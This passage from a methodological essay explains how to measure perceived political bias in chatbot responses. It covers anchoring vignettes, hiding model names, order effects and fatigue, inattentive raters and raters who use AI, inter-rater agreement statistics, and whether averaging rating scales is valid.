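| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 8 | 3 |

Raters A and B both gave the target a 6, but A found it more one-sided than the strong reference and B found it less one-sided than the mild one, which is the largest disagreement possible on the recoded scale. Raters C and D gave the target a 3 and an 8, but both placed it between the references.

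The recoding is less informative when a rater gives both references the same score. If both references and the target get a 5, the target's recoded score could be 2, 3 or 4. King and colleagues also treat references as tied when a rater puts them in the wrong order.

The method also reduces the ten-point scale to five levels, and every target rated above the strong reference gets the same score. *J* references produce 2*J* + 1 levels, so a third reference would give seven. But each reference adds reading time, and a careless rating of a reference affects the recoded score of every target that rater judges. If rater A had given the strong reference a 6, the target's recoded score would have dropped from 5 to 4. Statistical models can allow for this kind of error.

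Showing raters a reference response marked "this is a 7" trains them. To measure how they use the scale, the researcher should mix unmarked references in with the other responses, because references can measure this only if raters don't know the intended scores.

### Whether the references can be trusted

The recoding depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that a rater uses the scale the same way for the references and the target. Vignette equivalence means that all raters perceive the same amount of the quality in each reference, apart from random error.

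Response consistency is probably easier to achieve with chatbot responses than in the surveys in China and Mexico, because bias raters compare one response with another. The survey participants compared themselves with fictional people and may have held themselves to a different standard.

Vignette equivalence is more doubtful. Supporters of a higher minimum wage may perceive a reference that argues for one as less one-sided than opponents do. Suppose supporters give the two references a 2 and a 5 and the target a 3, while opponents give the references a 5 and an 8 and the target a 6. The recoded target is 3 for both groups. If the groups do perceive the target differently, the correction has removed the difference the researcher wanted to find.

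A reference about a question with no political sides, such as whether a town should replace a roundabout, would reduce this risk. But raters may tolerate more slant in an answer about roundabouts, which would violate response consistency. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes a similar trade-off in research on patients' quality of life. Detail helps patients understand a vignette in the same way, but it can also make the fictional patient seem less like them, so they may judge that patient by a different standard.

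*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions with health surveys in which adults aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries rated difficulties with mobility and cognition. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, and vignette equivalence held within some countries but not others. Ratings of texts may behave differently, but a researcher should still publish the original scores next to the recoded ones and check whether supporters and opponents see a similar gap between the references.

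### Hiding the model's name

People may judge a response partly by what they have heard about the model. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

- One group received no information about bias.
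- One read that AI systems can have biases, without any mention of a party.
- One read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed.
- One read that and also learned about political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photo of Altman beside a politician from that party.

After the conversation, participants placed ChatGPT on a five-point scale from "strong left-wing bias" to "strong right-wing bias". Both partisan warnings made Democrats and Republicans more likely to say it was biased against their party. The warnings also affected how much ChatGPT persuaded participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the group given no information and by 0.86 points in the group given the strongest warning, a 28% smaller change.

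The experiment doesn't show how many points a model's name would add to the rating of a single response. The question was about ChatGPT in general, and some participants may have repeated what they had just read. People who saw the strongest warning also argued more, so they may have received different replies.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested the effect of expectations about a model's quality rather than its bias. Each of 162 people read a page that described one of six GPT or Claude models accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one, and then used the model for three tasks. Before using it, people who read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who read the unflattering one. The gap was smaller after they used the model, but it remained.

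The quality of people's work with the model depended on its real capability, and the description had no significant effect. But the quality of their work did not significantly predict how their opinion of the model changed, with standardized coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for intelligence. Whether the model had met their expectations was a much better predictor, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50.

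The contrast between those numbers may be somewhat exaggerated. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human raters' scores. A noisy measure of quality would predict opinions poorly even if quality mattered. Asking "Did it meet your expectations?" is also close to asking people what they think of the model. The random assignment of descriptions is stronger evidence, because it shows that a description can change opinions of the same model.

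Both experiments support hiding the model's name when the purpose is to compare responses. Otherwise, a model with a partisan reputation could get a worse score for the same text. Researchers should also remove phrases in which a model names itself, and ask raters at the end which model they think wrote the responses. If raters guess better than chance, the blinding has partly failed. If bias scores for the same responses vary with the company raters guess, beliefs about the source may be affecting the scores.

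Raters should see the model's name when the study is meant to measure how people perceive a product as they normally encounter it. The most informative design is to show the same response to some raters with the model's real name and to others without a name. The difference between the two groups' ratings is the effect of the name. Researchers who also try false names have to tell participants afterward, as Morabito and colleagues did.

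Raters should be blind to the model's name, one another's scores, an LLM judge's score, and which response came from the version the researcher hopes will do better.

### Order, fatigue and length

A response's rating can depend on the responses the rater read just before it. Range-frequency theory predicts that a response will seem milder by contrast after a series of rants. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater of text subjectivity noticed a tendency to give lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

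A rater's score can also drift toward the one before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found this in ratings of machine translations on a 100-point scale. In two yes-or-no tasks, however, careful workers tended to switch answers. The direction of the effect is therefore hard to predict for bias ratings.

Adding raters doesn't remove order effects if they all see the responses in the same order. In the translation data, sentences that followed a good translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one when each sentence had one rating. When 15 ratings were averaged, the difference was still 0.12. If bias ratings on a ten-point scale had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations would be 0.3 points, enough to change the ranking of two similar responses.

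The solution is to give each rater a separate random order. The effects then differ from rater to rater and mostly cancel out in the average. To check for them, a researcher can subtract each rater's average from their scores and fit this equation:

rating = *a* + *b* × (the rater's previous rating) + *c* × (other raters' average for this response) + error

*b* is positive when ratings drift toward the previous one and negative when they move away from it (contrast). For the more reliable translation raters, *b* fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were getting used to the scale. This is another reason to start with practice items and discard those ratings.

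Long sessions tire raters, and Kern and colleagues suspect that fatigue lowered the quality of the second set of 50 labels in some versions of their tweet-labeling task. Chatbot answers take much longer to read than tweets. At 240 words a minute, reading twenty 300-word answers takes 25 minutes, not counting the time to judge them. Tired raters may answer faster and choose the same number repeatedly. Repeating a few responses within each half of the session helps detect fatigue, because tired raters should match their own earlier scores less closely in the second half.

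Researchers can also reduce fatigue by showing raters summaries, as Staab and colleagues did, but summaries lose detail. It is usually better to give each rater fewer responses and show them in full. If that costs too much and researchers use summaries, they should have some raters score a sample of the full responses to estimate how much the summaries change the scores.

### Inattentive raters

Random answers narrow the gap between the average scores of biased and balanced responses. If 20% of raters answer at random, a gap of 7 points shrinks to 5.6. Random answers may have narrowed the gap in the CAB study, where more than a third of raters failed the attention check.

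Attention checks catch some of these raters. On a ten-point scale, a random clicker passes an instruction such as "choose 3 for this item" 10% of the time, and passes two such instructions 1% of the time. A check should have an answer that no attentive rater would dispute. A response that the researcher considers obviously biased isn't a fair check, because an attentive rater may disagree.

For the same reason, low agreement with other raters is a poor reason to exclude someone from a study of perception. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) allowed such exclusions for subject specialists who were grading search results on documents in their field. In a bias study, the same rule could remove the only conservative who rated a response.

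The way that study handled exclusions is also worth copying. A separate team decided whom to exclude without considering the two measures the researchers were comparing. It excluded one person, and the researchers reported that restoring the 14 missing reviews would change the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. Morabito and colleagues likewise decided whom to exclude before analyzing the results and without knowing which description each person had read.

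### Raters who use AI

Failing an attention check doesn't show that a rater is a bot, and passing one no longer shows that a rater is human. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports criticism of a study that assumed respondents who failed were bots. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard checks.

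AI-generated ratings are especially damaging in a study of perceived bias. If several raters paste the response into similar chatbots, their scores may agree closely and make the ratings look reliable. If the ratings are supposed to test an LLM judge, the researcher may be comparing one model with another.

Fully automated raters still seem rare on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Robinson says in *The Bots Have Arrived* that the recruitment company CloudResearch has now detected fully automated agents on its own platforms.

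Raters who consult a chatbot while they work may be a bigger problem, though estimates vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and found AI-assisted answers in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) used more direct evidence, linking the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their work on Prolific. It found that AI-assisted submissions were rare but researchers routinely approved them.

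Tools that detect AI use can help, but a researcher shouldn't reject every rater the tools flag. Prolific reports that in its own tests, one set of its checks wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine cases, and 98.7% of flags were correct. The 98.7% figure depends on how common AI use was in the test. Suppose 10 of 1,000 raters use AI and the tool catches all of them. It will also flag about 6 of the other 990, so about 63% of the flags will be correct.

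In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that text detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents imitating a whole person. Combining clues from the respondent's behavior worked better. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, but a rater who only clicks a number produces no keystrokes. Asking raters to type a reason after a few of their ratings gives the researcher some to examine.

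Preventing AI use may not be enough to get good ratings. Xu and Malkin tried asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste. These measures reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data, perhaps because someone who would have pasted the question into a chatbot may not read the response carefully without one.

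## Measuring how far raters agree

Suppose three people rate how one-sided five chatbot answers about the minimum wage are, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Rater | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

No two raters gave any answer the same number, but all three ranked the answers in the same order. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024) separates agreement from reliability, which people often confuse. Agreement is how close the ratings of the same thing are to each other, and reliability is how well the ratings distinguish between different things despite error. The common coefficients combine the two in different ways, and for these fifteen ratings they range from −0.14 to 1.00.

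### Percentage agreement and weighted kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of responses to which two raters gave the same number:

agreement = matching ratings / responses rated by both

With three or more raters, researchers can average percent agreement over all pairs of raters or calculate the percentage of responses on which every rater agrees. The second method usually gives a lower figure, so researchers should state which one they used. In this example, both methods give 0%.

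Percentage agreement treats a one-point gap the same as a nine-point gap. It is useful to also report the average gap between raters, which measures the size of their disagreement in scale points. For example, if rater B scores one point above rater A, and rater C scores two points above B, the gaps between pairs are 1, 2 and 3 points, so the average gap is 2 points.

Raters also match by chance sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

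kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of responses on which two raters would match if they kept their overall mix of scores but assigned them to responses at random. The only scores A and B both used were 3, 6 and 7, and each rater gave each of these to one response in five. Their chance agreement is 3 × (1/5 × 1/5) = 0.12. Their observed agreement is 0, so kappa is (0 − 0.12) / 0.88 = −0.14. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance, which is misleading here because the two raters are always one point apart.

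Weighted kappa fixes this by giving larger gaps larger penalties:

weighted kappa = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ pᵢ qⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of responses that the first rater scored *i* and the second scored *j*, pᵢ is the share of the first rater's scores that were *i*, qⱼ is the share of the second rater's scores that were *j*, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for the gap between *i* and *j*. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance. The most common penalty is the squared gap, (i − j)², which gives a three-point gap nine times the penalty of a one-point gap.

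Raters A and B always differ by one point, so their average squared gap is 1. Pairing each of A's five ratings with each of B's gives the average squared gap expected by chance, which is 7.88. Weighted kappa for A and B is therefore 1 − 1/7.88 = 0.87. It is 0.63 for B and C and 0.43 for A and C.

The choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary, and it changes the result. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, describe two observers who rated a teacher on 35 items, each on a four-point scale. Kappa was 0.61 without weights, 0.68 when the penalty was the gap between the two ratings, and 0.77 when it was the square of that gap. Readers therefore need to know which penalty, if any, a paper used when it reports kappa.

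The usual form of weighted kappa measures agreement between two raters who have both rated every response. With three raters, the simplest extension is to average kappa over the three pairs, which gives 0.65 here.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Most studies of perceived bias have many raters, each of whom sees only some of the responses. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same response. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data, whichever responses they belong to. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when two ratings of the same response are, on average, no closer than two ratings picked at random.

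The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For ordinal data, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, bases it on how many ratings lie between two points:

disagreement between points c and k = (n_c + … + n_k − (n_c + n_k)/2)²

Each *n* is the number of times raters used that point. In the example, raters used 2 once, 3 twice and 4 once, so the disagreement between a 2 and a 4 is (1 + 2 + 1 − 1)² = 9. This formula doesn't assume that the steps on the scale are equal, but it makes the distance between two points depend on how often raters used them and the points between them, which is a little odd.

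For the three raters, Dₒ is 16.0 and Dₑ is 39.4, so ordinal alpha is 1 − 16.0/39.4 = 0.59. Alpha is 0.56 with ordinary squared gaps, which assume equal steps between scale points.

Krippendorff works through an example with four observers, twelve items and seven missing ratings. The calculation leaves out an item with only one rating, because there is no other rating to compare it with, and uses all the remaining ratings. Alpha is 0.74 if the numbers are treated only as category names, 0.82 if they are treated as ordinal, and 0.85 if the steps between them are treated as equal.

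*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations with unordered categories in which up to half the ratings were deleted at random. Alpha hardly changed. Fleiss' K, a common alternative that has to discard every item with a missing rating, was off by more than 20% when half the ratings were missing. Bias ratings may not go missing at random, though. If raters skip the answers they find hardest to judge, alpha will probably be too high.

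### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. It divides the variance into three parts:

- **V(responses)** is how much the responses differ from one another.
- **V(raters)** is how much the raters differ in severity.
- **V(rest)** is everything else, including random error and one rater's particular reaction to one response.

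The two main versions differ in whether severity counts as error:

ICC for consistency = V(responses) / (V(responses) + V(rest))

ICC for absolute agreement = V(responses) / (V(responses) + V(raters) + V(rest))

For the three raters, the steps are:

1. A's ratings average 4.6. Their squared distances from 4.6 add up to 17.2, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of responses) gives a variance of 4.3. B's and C's ratings have the same pattern, so V(responses) = 4.3.
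2. The raters' averages are 4.6, 5.6 and 7.6. Their squared distances from the overall average of 5.93 add up to 4.67, and dividing by 2 gives V(raters) = 2.33.
3. After subtracting each rater's own average, the three rows are identical, so V(rest) = 0. (With real data it would be above zero, and the first two variances would need a correction for it.)
4. The ICC for consistency is 4.3 / 4.3 = 1.00.
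5. The ICC for absolute agreement is 4.3 / (4.3 + 2.33) = 0.65.

Consistency is enough for ranking these responses, because all three raters would rank them the same way. Absolute agreement matters when someone reads a score as a level of perceived bias. Suppose a company revises every response that scores 7 or more. It would revise one response if it used A's scores, two if it used B's and three if it used C's.

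Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both versions when they differ. The gap between them shows that some raters are systematically harsher than others.

The consistency figure is valid for ranking only if the same raters score every response. If A alone rates answer 5 and gives it a 7, while C alone rates answer 3 and gives it an 8, answer 3 looks more biased, although all three raters would rate answer 5 as more biased.

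When each response has its own separate set of raters, the right choice is the one-way ICC. It equals V(responses) divided by the sum of V(responses) and the variance among ratings of the same response. Differences in rater severity count as error here because the data can't separate them from other sources of error.

Many studies fall between these designs because their raters overlap on only some responses. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022) say that older guidelines ignore this case, so researchers analyze their data as if it came from one of the simpler designs. It is better to estimate the variances with a statistical model that allows for missing ratings. Ten Hove and colleagues also argue that researchers should almost never treat their raters as the only ones of interest.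 That seems clearly right for perceived bias, where the raters stand in for a larger group of readers.

| Situation | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two raters who rated everything | Weighted kappa or ICC |
| Same raters for every response, used for ranking | ICC for consistency |
| Same raters for every response, read as levels | ICC for absolute agreement |
| Different raters for each response | One-way ICC |
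| Partly overlapping raters or missing ratings | Ordinal alpha, or an ICC from a model of the variances |

The ICC assumes that the points on a scale are equally spaced, which may not be true of a bias scale. This may matter less than it seems. In the data that de Raadt and colleagues studied, an ICC and two rank correlations, which use only the order of the ratings, nearly always led to the same conclusion about reliability.

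### One rater or the average of many

Every coefficient so far describes individual ratings, but researchers usually publish averages. Averages are more reliable because the raters' errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much:

reliability of an average of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single rating. If *r* is 0.30, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.90 / 1.60 = 0.56, and the average of ten has a reliability of 3.0 / 3.7 = 0.81.

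| One rater | Three raters | Ten raters | Thirty raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With enough raters, almost any question will produce a reliable average. *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* reports an extreme case, in which 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of all 265.

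The 0.99 means that another 265 people of the same kind would produce nearly the same averages, not that the raters agreed. If half of all readers gave an answer a 2 and the other half gave it an 8, the average would reliably be close to 5 even though no reader chose 5.

A paper should therefore say "the average of ten ratings had a reliability of 0.81", not "raters agreed well (0.81)", and it should also give the single-rater reliability of 0.30. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) says the choice between the two figures depends on how people will use the ratings. If a company will later have one employee check each answer, the single-rater figure is the relevant one, even if the pilot study had ten raters.

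The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent, which they aren't if everyone reads the responses in the same order.

Reliability is easier to interpret when converted into scale points. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a single-rater reliability of 0.30. The error in one rating then has a standard deviation of 2.5 × √0.70 = 2.1 points. Averaging ten raters reduces this to 2.1 / √10 = 0.66, giving a margin of error of about ±1.3 points. Two answers that average 5 and 6 can't be ranked with any confidence, even though the ten-rater average has a reliability of 0.81, which may seem high.

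### When nearly every response seems unbiased

Reliability depends on the responses as well as the raters. Suppose the error variance is 1. If the responses run from balanced summaries to propaganda, with a variance of 4, the ICC is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. If the developer then fixes the worst answers and the variance drops to 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20, even though the raters are as precise as before.

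Kappa and alpha fall for a similar reason. Raters who nearly always choose "unbiased" will often match by chance. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026), which tests models for stereotypes, provides an example. Two reviewers checked 200 test items for critical errors. One flagged 6 items and the other flagged 17, including 5 that both flagged.

The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 187 of 200 items, or 93.5%. If each had flagged items at random at their actual rate, they would be expected to agree on 89%, so kappa is (0.935 − 0.890) / (1 − 0.890) = 0.41. Of the 187 agreements, 182 were on items that neither reviewer flagged. Both flagged only 5 of the 18 items that at least one of them flagged, and this is the most useful figure if the aim is to find faulty items.

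A larger study of response quality shows the same pattern. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had three trained raters score each of 5,364 model responses on six qualities. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but alpha averaged only 0.28. The quality with more exact agreement could even have the lower alpha:

| Quality | All three raters match | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
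| Conciseness | 88% | 0.15 |
| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 |

Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute the low alphas to skewed ratings, and they have other evidence that the raters were competent. The raters passed over 97% of attention checks, and 91% of their scores on a sample of responses fell within the range given by a more expert team. But skew inflates the second figure, because a rater who gave nearly everything the top score could often fall within the experts' range. For conciseness, the correlation between the two teams' average scores was only 0.12, even though 95% of scores were within that range.

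I think a low agreement coefficient on skewed data is more than a statistical artifact. If every answer seems about equally unbiased, the ratings can't rank the answers, and the coefficient should be low. It is misleading only as a measure of the raters' skill.

Researchers can deal with skew by publishing the full distribution of ratings alongside the coefficient and the percentage agreement. Koo and Li recommend testing reliability on at least 30 varied items with at least three raters. Adding deliberately slanted answers makes the set more varied but also raises the coefficient, so researchers should report the result for ordinary answers separately.

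### Longer scales and harder judgments

Exact agreement is lower on longer scales because there are more ways to differ. Two people who choose at random match 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 10% on a ten-point one.

Careful raters also match less often on a scale with more points, even when reliability goes up slightly. Take the earlier example in which perceived bias runs from 0 to 100 and a rater's noise has a standard deviation of 15. Ignoring the ends of the scale, two raters reading the same response would match about 35% of the time on a five-point scale and 18% on a ten-point scale. If perceived bias varies across responses with a standard deviation of 20, the ICC would be 0.61 with five points and 0.63 with ten.

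Percentage agreement is a poor way to compare studies with different scales. In a study by Zapf and colleagues, four pathologists rated 50 breast cancer samples. All four agreed on 10% of the samples for a measure with ten categories and on 96% for a measure with two. The two measures covered different things, so scale length may not explain the whole gap, but it must explain some of it.

Agreement also depends on what raters have to judge. The models in *BiAxisBias* had to choose an answer and then explain it. One model chose "man" to complete a sentence about who is better suited to careers in science and technology, then explained that this was an inaccurate stereotype. Two people independently coded the choices and the explanations in 80 responses, a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases.

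| What they coded | Categories | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Five | 92.5% | 0.88 |
| Explanation | Five | 48.7% | 0.37 |
| Explanation | Two | 84.4% | 0.60 |

The five categories for explanations were endorsement, qualified endorsement, neutral analysis, denial and refusal. A choice is usually a word or letter that coders can read off, but they have to interpret an explanation to decide whether it partly endorses a stereotype or only analyzes it.

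Merging the five categories into "biased" and "not biased" raised agreement a lot. Much of the disagreement was therefore about finer distinctions. Some of the improvement came from leaving out cases, because the two-category figure covers only 64 of the 80 responses. In a broader sample of 300 responses, agreement on explanations was already 72.9% with five categories. The coders classified a model's stance rather than rating how biased it seemed, but a ten-point bias rating requires at least as much interpretation.

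### Where the cut-offs come from

Many papers describe their coefficients with words such as "substantial". The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed the best-known labels for kappa in 1977 and admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. *Comparison of SDSG and CARDS classifications for L5/S1 lumbar degenerative spondylolisthesis*, a study of a spinal disorder, uses these labels. The ICC has at least two competing sets, one from Koo and Li and one in *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*.

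| Set of labels | Lowest | | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Slight: up to 0.20 | Fair: 0.21–0.40 | Moderate: 0.41–0.60 | Substantial: 0.61–0.80 | Near perfect: above 0.80 |
| Koo and Li | Poor: below 0.50 | Moderate: 0.50–0.75 | Good: 0.75–0.90 | | Excellent: above 0.90 |
| Thyroid study | Poor: below 0.40 | Fair: 0.40–0.59 | Good: 0.60–0.74 | | Excellent: above 0.74 |

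The three raters' ICC of 0.65 counts as "substantial", "moderate" or "good", depending on which set of cutoffs you use. Content analysts are often stricter about alpha, requiring at least 0.80, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

None of these cut-offs accounts for skew, the length of the scale or the number of raters behind each score. Zapf and colleagues warn that values from different studies may not be comparable, because the coefficients depend so much on how common each category is. A better test is whether the margin of error is small enough for the decision at hand. A reliability of 0.60 may be high enough to pick the ten most slanted answers out of a thousand to reread, but far too low to rank two similar models publicly.

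The coefficient also has a margin of error. Koo and Li give an example with 30 items and three raters in which the ICC is 0.93 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.88 to 0.97. They recommend judging reliability by the interval rather than the single estimate.

Researchers usually find the confidence interval for alpha by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recalculating alpha. Zapf and colleagues found that intervals from Krippendorff's own bootstrap procedure typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time instead of 95%. Drawing whole items, each with all its ratings, worked much better.

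### What low agreement can mean

Kumar and colleagues found agreement of at most 0.20 among crowd workers. Agreement that low could mean that raters were careless, that the question was vague, or that people see bias differently. Skewed ratings or differences in severity could also be the cause, but the distribution of ratings will show the first and the gap between the two ICCs will show the second.

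If each person rates a response only once, researchers can't distinguish a rater's particular reaction to it from random error, as ten Hove and colleagues point out. Having raters score some responses again a week later lets researchers separate the two.

Suppose the ICC for absolute agreement between different raters is 0.30, so 30% of the variance comes from the responses. If the same ICC between a rater's first and second ratings is 0.90, another 60% comes from lasting differences between raters and 10% from noise, which means the raters hold stable but different opinions. If this second ICC is 0.35 instead, lasting differences account for 5% and noise for 65%. Raters who remember their first answers will look more stable than they are, so researchers should mix the repeated responses in with many others.

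A lot of noise suggests that raters are careless or tired, or that the judgment is too hard. Attention checks can identify people who aren't reading, but they don't test fine judgment. The checks in *Play Favorites* included responses with the words in reverse order, which anyone reading them would notice. If raters pass the checks and are still inconsistent, the scale may require distinctions they can't make.

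A careless rater who gives every response a 5 will match their earlier ratings exactly, so it helps to check the range of scores each rater uses as well as their consistency. Vanbelle and colleagues add that a negative weighted kappa may mean that one of the raters has read the scale backward.

Raters' written reasons can show whether they keep disagreeing because the question is vague or because their views differ. Some raters might give an answer about the minimum wage an 8, for example, while others give it a 2. If the first group complains about the answer's tone and the second praises its coverage of both sides, the groups interpreted the question differently. If both groups mention that the answer leaves out small businesses but only one minds, they understood the question the same way and disagree about the answer.

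Another test is to randomly assign new raters to the old question or a more precise one, such as "How one-sided are the arguments in this response?" If raters agree more on the precise question, vagueness caused some of the disagreement. The new wording shouldn't include detailed scoring rules, because those would train the raters. High agreement still doesn't show that the points on the scale work as intended.

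Researchers should replace careless raters and rewrite a vague question. But if raters disagree because they hold different views, especially along political lines, that disagreement is part of what the study is meant to measure, and averaging more ratings would only hide it.

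## Turning ratings into scores

The usual way to score a model is to average its ratings, which assumes that the points on the scale are equally spaced. If they aren't, the averages can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose four people rate model X's answers for bias and all give 5, and four people rate model Y's answers 1, 1, 8 and 8. X averages 5 and Y averages 4.5, so X seems more biased. But if ratings of 1, 5 and 8 really stand for 1, 4 and 10 units of perceived bias, X averages 4 and Y averages 5.5.

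Much milder unevenness is enough to reverse this ranking. Half of Y's ratings are four steps below X's, and the other half are three steps above. Y therefore has the higher average if the three steps from 5 to 8 cover more perceived bias than the four steps from 1 to 5, which happens when each upper step is more than a third larger than each lower one.

A researcher can check whether a ranking depends on equal steps by comparing the share of ratings at or above each point:

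| Model | At or above 2, 3, 4 and 5 | At or above 6, 7 and 8 | At or above 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Y | 50% | 50% | 0% |

An average rating is 1 plus the sum of these nine shares, so X gets 1 + 4 = 5 and Y gets 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5. If the steps between points are unequal, some shares count more than others. X has larger shares at the low points and Y has larger shares at the high ones, so their ranking depends on the weights. If one model's share were equal or larger at every point, changing the spacing could not reverse the ranking as long as the points stayed in order.

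Medians don't depend on the spacing, but they discard a lot of information. Y's median could be anything from 1 to 8, and quite different models can share a median of 3.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tested how much the spacing matters in practice. They measure unevenness as the standard deviation of a scale's steps divided by the largest possible standard deviation. Equal steps score 0, and a scale on which one step covers the whole range scores 1. For models X and Y, an unevenness of about 0.045 is enough to produce a tie. In the researchers' experiments, people's use of scales was only mildly uneven.

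They then reanalyzed 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 25% of the results could change direction under plausibly uneven spacing between scale points, and about 60% could under any spacing that kept the points in order. Roughly 95% of the results originally significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under any such spacing, but comparisons of size, such as how much extra income would make up for unemployment, were sensitive to the spacing.

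People may use a bias scale less evenly than a life-satisfaction scale, so these percentages don't carry over directly, but the pattern probably does. It is safer to claim that an update reduced perceived bias than that it reduced perceived bias twice as much as the last update.

### The dispute over averages

Averages can also mislead when the steps are equal. Suppose readers' perceptions of two models both average 2 on an underlying scale, with a standard deviation of 1 for model P and 3 for model Q. Each reader chooses the nearest point from 1 to 10. A reader whose perception of Q is −1 has to choose 1, while a reader whose perception is 7 can choose 7. Raising the low values to 1 brings Q's average rating to 2.8, but P's only to 2.1. Q would look more biased than P even if its underlying average were 1.5, because its ratings would then average 2.5.

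Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that treating the steps between ratings as equal can create a difference where none exists, hide a real one or reverse it. Averaging several questions doesn't solve the problem. They also surveyed articles that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals, and every article that analyzed ordinal data treated the steps as equal. *Ordinal Models*, a set of slides, gives the number of these articles as 68.

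A weakness of the P and Q example is that it assumes some readers perceive less than no bias in Q's answers, and it isn't clear what that would mean. If "not at all biased" is a true minimum, then Q's answers do seem more biased on average, and the ratings rank the models correctly. About 7% of Q's ratings would be 7 or higher, compared with almost none of P's. A company that worries about complaints should care about that difference whatever the underlying averages are.

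*Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) makes a more general version of this objection. Standard ordinal models assume that perceptions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Researchers can test that assumption but rarely do, and it may be as wrong as the assumption of equal steps. The article concludes that for items with three to six points, treating the numbers as continuous is as defensible as treating them as ordinal. It is about factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind the answers to many questions, so it only indirectly supports averaging single ratings.

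Other defenders of averages argue that t-tests and similar methods work well on rating data, including Norman (2010) in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* reports simulations in which these methods lost only a modest amount of power, which could be recovered with samples about 25% larger. But *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* explains that what the numbers measure is a separate question from whether a test's assumptions are met. A t-test can correctly detect a difference between two models' average ratings without showing that their average perceived bias differs.

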